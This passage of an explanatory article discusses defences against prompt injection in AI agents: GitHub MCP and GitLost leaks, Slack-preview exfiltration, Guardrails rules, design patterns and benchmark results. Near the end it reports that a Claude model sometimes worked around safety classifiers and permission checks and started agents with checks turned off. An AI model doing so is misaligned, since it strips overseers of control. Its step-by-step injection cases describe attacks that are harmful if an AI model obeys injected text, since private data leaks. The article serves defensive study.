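In May 2026 the US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, attributed the leak to blanket access and a lack of fine-grained authorisation, which supports the critics. But the agency also wrote that this let "malicious or compromised tools" leak the data, although Milanta and Beurer-Kellner had used no such tools.

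In July 2026, more than a year after the disclosure, the security company Noma reported a similar attack on GitHub's own product. The attack, called GitLost, targeted GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that runs AI agents on repositories. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the attacker only had to post one issue on a public repository. The agent then read a private repository and published its contents in a public comment. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported the researchers' view that no code change could fix the flaw, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) described the workflow as misconfigured. Both descriptions can be true, because narrower access would have contained the attack even if the flaw itself can't be fixed in code. But the case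 also supports Beurer-Kellner's point that people can't be relied on to restrict access.

### What GitHub, MCP and the clients have changed

GitHub made a first relevant change in August 2025, when its remote MCP server began scanning tool calls involving public repositories for credentials such as passwords and keys, and blocking calls that contained them. GitHub acknowledged that this would not stop leaks of other data, so the salary and the moving plan would still have leaked.

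In December 2025 GitHub's server also began removing invisible characters and hidden formatting from issues and pull requests by default. This would not have stopped the May attack either, because Milanta and Beurer-Kellner had written their issue in plain, visible English. A new optional setting called lockdown mode would have stopped it. In this mode, the server withholds content in public repositories if its author lacks push access, which is the right to change the code directly. GitHub could therefore block this route of attack on the server after all, but only by hiding outsiders' issues that an agent's owner may want it to read.

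DevClass had called an early proposal for such a filter crude because it would also remove many useful contributions. GitHub's documentation reflects the same trade-off, describing lockdown mode as safe to turn off for workflows that sort issues from all users or detect spam, if they have other suitable safeguards. A developer who tested the mode in August 2026 found another limitation, described in Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026). On a repository where he was not a collaborator, the server blocked both an outsider's issue and one whose author probably had push access. Both times, the error was that his token did not let the server look up the author's permissions.

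MCP has changed less on this point. Anthropic has since donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation (Willison, 2026). Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach hints to their tools, for instance that a tool only reads data or that it deals with outside parties. In a March 2026 blog post about these hints, the protocol's maintainers adopted Willison's lethal trifecta and wrote that risk depends on the whole session, because users combine tools from several servers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Toxic flow analysis rests on similar reasoning. The maintainers also warned that an untrusted server can lie in its hints, and that real guarantees have to come from sandboxes or network controls.

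Employees of GitHub and OpenAI have proposed further labels for trust and sensitivity, which would give clients some of the information that toxic flow analysis needs. In April 2026 the Model Context Protocol interest group on tool hints still listed the proposal as a draft. The specification of 28 July 2026 tightened the rules for authorisation, but Model Context Protocol (2026) announced no measure against prompt injection. The specification also makes it easier for a server to pause a tool call and ask the user to confirm, which may help indirectly. The database company Supabase plans to use this before deleting data, and GitHub could do the same before an agent publishes anything. Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, concluded that the new design leaves developers to build the critical security boundaries themselves.

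Clients vary in their support for the hints. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) explained that OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI uses them to decide when to ask for approval. But in March 2026 the MCP maintainers wrote that most clients still treated installing a server as sufficient proof of trust, and that none showed the hints in their approval prompts. In July, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described a feature that lets administrators authorise a server once for a whole organisation. This gives companies more control over which servers their employees use, but most would presumably approve GitHub's official one.

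## How does he think agents should be secured, and does the evidence support him?

Beurer-Kellner wants ordinary software around the model to limit what an agent can do, whatever the model has read. He and Milanta argued for this in Invariant Labs' post on the GitHub attack, where a simple injection worked on Claude 4 Opus despite its extensive safety training. They wrote that such training "cannot anticipate the specific security requirements of every deployment scenario". For example, one company may want its agent to send salary data to a payroll firm, while another would treat the same email as a leak.

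A developer can write such a rule into the model's prompt, but the model also reads the attacker's text and may follow that instead. A program that checks each tool call applies the rule no matter how the attacker words the injection. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner wrote that such programs and safety training should complement each other.

### From the 2024 analyser to Guardrails

The idea is older than MCP. In *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees*, Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2024) proposed an analyser that checks an agent's actions against written rules before each tool call. The analyser keeps a trace of the session's messages, tool calls and tool outputs. Each rule consists of variables and conditions, and the analyser stops the call if it can match the variables to elements of the trace so that every condition holds. One condition, written a → b, holds if a comes before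 b in the trace.

Their main example was an agent that summarised customer feedback from a spreadsheet and sent the summary to its own user on Slack. The spreadsheet's contents could leak even though only the user received the message, because Slack automatically opened links to show previews. An attacker could submit feedback that made the agent add a link to the attacker's server with the spreadsheet's contents in it, and Slack would send them there when it opened the link. Balunović and colleagues found this weakness in two widely used products, whose makers then fixed it.

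Once the agent has read a Google spreadsheet or document, their rule blocks any Slack message with previews turned on. The agent can still send its summary with previews off. They also ran a prompt injection detector on five sample comments. The detector missed the injection and flagged a harmless comment.

The analyser guarantees only that the agent breaks none of the rules in its policy, so the rules have to be right. One of the paper's own example rules is meant to stop an agent that has read personal data from emailing anyone except the document's owner, but as printed it blocks emails to the owner and allows all others. The arrow can also block harmless messages, because it checks only whether the agent saw private data before sending a message, not whether the message contains any.

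### One repository per session

Invariant's later product, Guardrails, uses rules of the same form. In the GitHub post, Milanta and Beurer-Kellner gave one that limits an agent to a single repository per session. If a and b are both calls to GitHub's repository tools, Guardrails blocks b when

a → b and (owner(a), repo(a)) ≠ (owner(b), repo(b))

In the Pac-Man demonstration, this rule would stop the agent when it moved from the public repository to a private one, before any private file entered its context. Unlike a narrow access token, the rule doesn't tie the agent to a repository chosen in advance, so the agent can work on the game in one session and on a private project in the next.

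The malicious issue can still influence what the agent does inside the Pac-Man repository, such as which code it puts in a pull request. The rule covers only repository tools, so it does not protect private data in a mailbox or stop the agent from sending data out by email. Because the rule applies to one session at a time, an agent with long-term memory could save private text in one session and publish it in another.

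The rule also forbids useful work, such as fixing a public bug with the help of private code or changing the same setting in several projects. Even a normal contribution to someone else's project can break the rule, because contributors usually edit a copy under their own account and then open a pull request on the original. A better rule might block an agent from publishing to a public repository only after it has read a private one. But enforcing that would require knowing which repositories are private, and their names don't show this.

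The post also recommended Invariant's scanner MCP-scan, now called Snyk Agent Scan. According to Snyk, it finds the agents, MCP servers and skills on a computer and checks them for problems such as tool poisoning and toxic flows. Unlike Guardrails, which blocks calls, the scanner reports risks.

### Six designs for safer agents

A more radical approach is to build the agent so that outside text can't control it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six ways to do this. Its 14 authors, from Invariant, IBM, Google, ETH and elsewhere, are listed alphabetically, which is the only reason Beurer-Kellner comes first. Tramèr was the corresponding author.

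Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The six patterns apply it in different ways:

1. Action-selector: the model turns the user's request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. A shop's chatbot could use this to send customers a link to their last order.
2. Plan-then-execute: the model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data, and the software allows only those calls.
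3. Map-reduce: a separate model with no harmful tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can get itself misclassified but can't affect how the system treats the others.
4. Dual LLM, an idea of Willison's: one model plans and calls tools but never sees outside text. A second model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes the second model's results to the tools without showing them to the first.
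5. Code-then-execute: the model writes a complete program for the task before the system touches untrusted data. The program can call tools and use models without tools to process text.
6. Context-minimisation: the system deletes text from the context once it has served its purpose. A chatbot could turn a customer's question into a database search, for instance, and then write its answer without seeing the question again.

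To show what a fixed plan protects, they imagine an assistant with access to a user's calendar and email. The user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The assistant plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email John Doe. An attacker who hides an instruction in a calendar invitation can't add a third call or change the recipient. But the assistant writes the email after reading the calendar, so the attacker can still change what it says and could, for example, insert an invented meeting or a request to approve something.

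The recipient is safe here because it comes from the user's request. If the user instead asks the assistant to reply to an email with the information the sender wants, the sender may be the attacker. A hidden instruction could make the assistant look up more information than the user intended and conceal it in the reply. The dual LLM pattern doesn't fully solve this problem either, because the model that drafts the reply still reads the attacker's text.

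Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that these designs make agents less flexible. They thought reliable guarantees were not possible for general-purpose agents with current language models, and recommended building agents for specific applications and combining several patterns. But Beurer-Kellner has himself observed that people want general agents. Guardrails is meant to keep the agent general and restrict it while it runs, which disrupts its work less but leaves more for the rules to catch.

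### Do restrictions outside the model work?

The first evidence came from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment that Beurer-Kellner helped build. It simulates office work, Slack, travel booking and online banking, and combines 97 agent tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security tests. Ordinary code checks whether the agent completed the task and whether the attack succeeded, because an injection might also fool a language model used as judge.

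One defence they tried was a tool filter, in which the model chooses the tools it needs before reading any outside data and the software disables the rest. If the user wants a summary of their emails, for example, the agent can't send any. With the filter, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded 7.5% of the time. In a separate experiment without defences, an attack that used the right names for the user and the model succeeded 47.7% of the time. But in 17% of the tests, the tools the agent needed for its task were also enough for the attack, so even a perfect choice of tools would not have helped. The filter also fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need.

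These figures are for 2024 models and fairly simple attacks. Later systems enforce finer restrictions. CaMeL, by Debenedetti and other researchers, uses the code-then-execute pattern. It completed 67–77% of tasks securely, according to a later summary by Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* introduced Microsoft's FIDES in 2025. FIDES labels data by how trustworthy and confidential it is and enforces rules based on the labels. It stopped some types of attack completely.

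Results from 2026 are mixed. *CapLite* (2026) presents a defence for agents that run on small language models. One component, the mediator, keeps values from untrusted data out of the sensitive parts of a tool call, such as the recipient of a message. When the researchers removed it, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded, including at least one on each of the eight models. But the agents also completed 5.6 percentage points more of their tasks when not under attack, a large gain given that the full system completed only about a quarter of its tasks.

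*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, is the clearest evidence against system-level defences. It adapted two of them, one modelled on CaMeL and one called Progent, to command-line agents. Neither measurably reduced successful attacks on any of five models. Progent also cut completed tasks by 64–75% on three of the four models where this was measured. A Llama model that Meta had trained to resist injections did better than the ordinary version.

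The result applies only to these adaptations of CaMeL and Progent. Command-line agents may also be particularly hard to secure. A single command-line tool can read files, change them and send them elsewhere, so allowing or forbidding the whole tool achieves little. An email tool is easier to restrict because a rule only has to check the recipient.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, firmly support Beurer-Kellner's position. They hid secrets in models' instructions and built an automated attacker that kept improving its attempts to extract them. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A filter that checked the output with fixed rules leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But this was an easy case for a filter, because the developer knew the secret in advance. It is much harder to recognise that a sentence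 about moving to South America is private. Most of the research team work for Swept AI, whose product they recommend in the paper.

### CommandSans: removing instructions from what agents read

Beurer-Kellner has also worked on a defence that offers no guarantees. In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to search the results of tool calls for instructions addressed to an AI. The software deletes those instructions and passes the rest to the agent. In an email, it should remove a hidden command to the assistant but keep the sender's request that the recipient mail a form.

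CommandSans is part of the system around the agent's model and leaves that model unchanged, so it is not a model-level defence. Unlike the fixed rules in Guardrails, it relies on a learned judgement that can be wrong. It is a filter, in the terms of the design patterns paper. Its 279-million-parameter model can only label words, so an attacker can't make it carry out instructions.

The first version learned from 4,000 harmless examples. A second version also learned from made-up attacks and gave these results on AgentDojo:

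| Model | Successful attacks, without → with | Tasks completed when not under attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.7% → 3.5% | 69.1% → 77.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% → 0.7% | 88.7% → 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% → 0.8% | 79.4% → 74.2% |

The number of completed tasks rose in some cases and fell in others, by between four and eight of the 97, and Das and colleagues did not consider the losses significant. A conventional detector that halted the agent at any suspected attack stopped every attack, but agents using it completed fewer than 10% of their tasks.

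CommandSans was weaker on code. In one test with GPT-4o, the first version only reduced the success rate of attacks on questions about code from 35.5% to 35.0%, because it removed the instructions but left the malicious code. When experts tried to get past CommandSans, 2.8% of attempts succeeded, compared with 34.4% without it. Retraining stopped most of the successful attacks, but one that avoided giving a direct instruction still worked. *PARSE* (2026) raises the possibility that CommandSans would delete too much from legal and financial documents, which are full of commanding language, but nobody had tested this.

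### The case for relying on better models

Models have become much harder to hijack since AgentDojo. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic reported that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. Shaikh and Montaruli independently tested tool poisoning and found almost the same rate for Fable 5. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5's sister model, Mythos 5, had the best result so far on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

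Progress has continued since those models came out in June 2026. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the next system card, noted better resistance to indirect prompt injection. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test.

Unlike a rule, a model that resists injected instructions protects users who never write a policy, and it doesn't block work that needs two repositories. It may also detect a calendar entry written to alter an email, which a fixed plan would allow. *ReasAlign* (2026), which proposes a model-level defence, accepts that system-level designs are effective but criticises the complex policies and software they require. Even Debenedetti and colleagues, including Beurer-Kellner, expected in 2024 that stopping stronger attacks would probably take major advances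 in models' ability to tell instructions from data.

But a low rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.41% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.0041)²⁰⁰ ≈ 56%

Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one text will often resist similar ones, so the true figure could be much lower, though not zero. Many agents also run on models far less resistant than Anthropic's. Better models don't remove the need for local rules either. Even without an injection, an agent can send salary data to the wrong firm because nobody told it which firm was allowed.

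More capable models also create a problem for system-level defences. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a task. In fewer than 0.01% of cases, it started other agents with the checks turned off. A restriction only works if the agent can't switch it off, so the software that enforces it has to run outside the agent's control.

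### The README problem

Beurer-Kellner's remark that an agent has to follow a README to install a library conflicts with some of his own proposals. The safest version of a coding agent in the design patterns paper never reads outside documentation directly. Instead, a second model converts the documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters, for example. This conversion would probably remove the installation steps along with any injection.

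CommandSans handles the example better because it removes only instructions addressed to an AI, and a README usually addresses its steps to a person. But an attacker can address a person too, and CommandSans might have missed the malicious GitHub issue in the Pac-Man demonstration because the issue read like a request to the project's maintainer. CommandSans would also make agent skills useless by removing their instructions.

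Rules about actions fit the README case best. The agent can read all the steps, but the software only lets it install packages, not open password files or contact unknown websites. The model still has to decide which steps make sense, and these rules don't detect whether a package is malicious, but they reduce the damage from a wrong decision.

### His company's interest in the remedy

Besides recommending its own products, Invariant used the GitHub post to invite readers to join an early-access security programme. Snyk now requires an account to use Agent Scan and asks security teams to contact it for continuous company-wide monitoring.

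Researchers outside Invariant also make the general case for system-level security. Microsoft researchers developed FIDES, and researchers from Google and IBM co-wrote the design patterns paper. That paper doesn't recommend Guardrails, and even warns that lists of allowed and forbidden actions can be incomplete or out of date.

There is less evidence for Invariant's own product. Balunović and colleagues demonstrated the analyser on a few examples but did not measure how many attacks it stops or how much useful work it prevents. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner gave no such figures for the one-repository rule either. CommandSans has much better test results, but three of its four authors were Snyk employees, and the first author did the work as an intern there.
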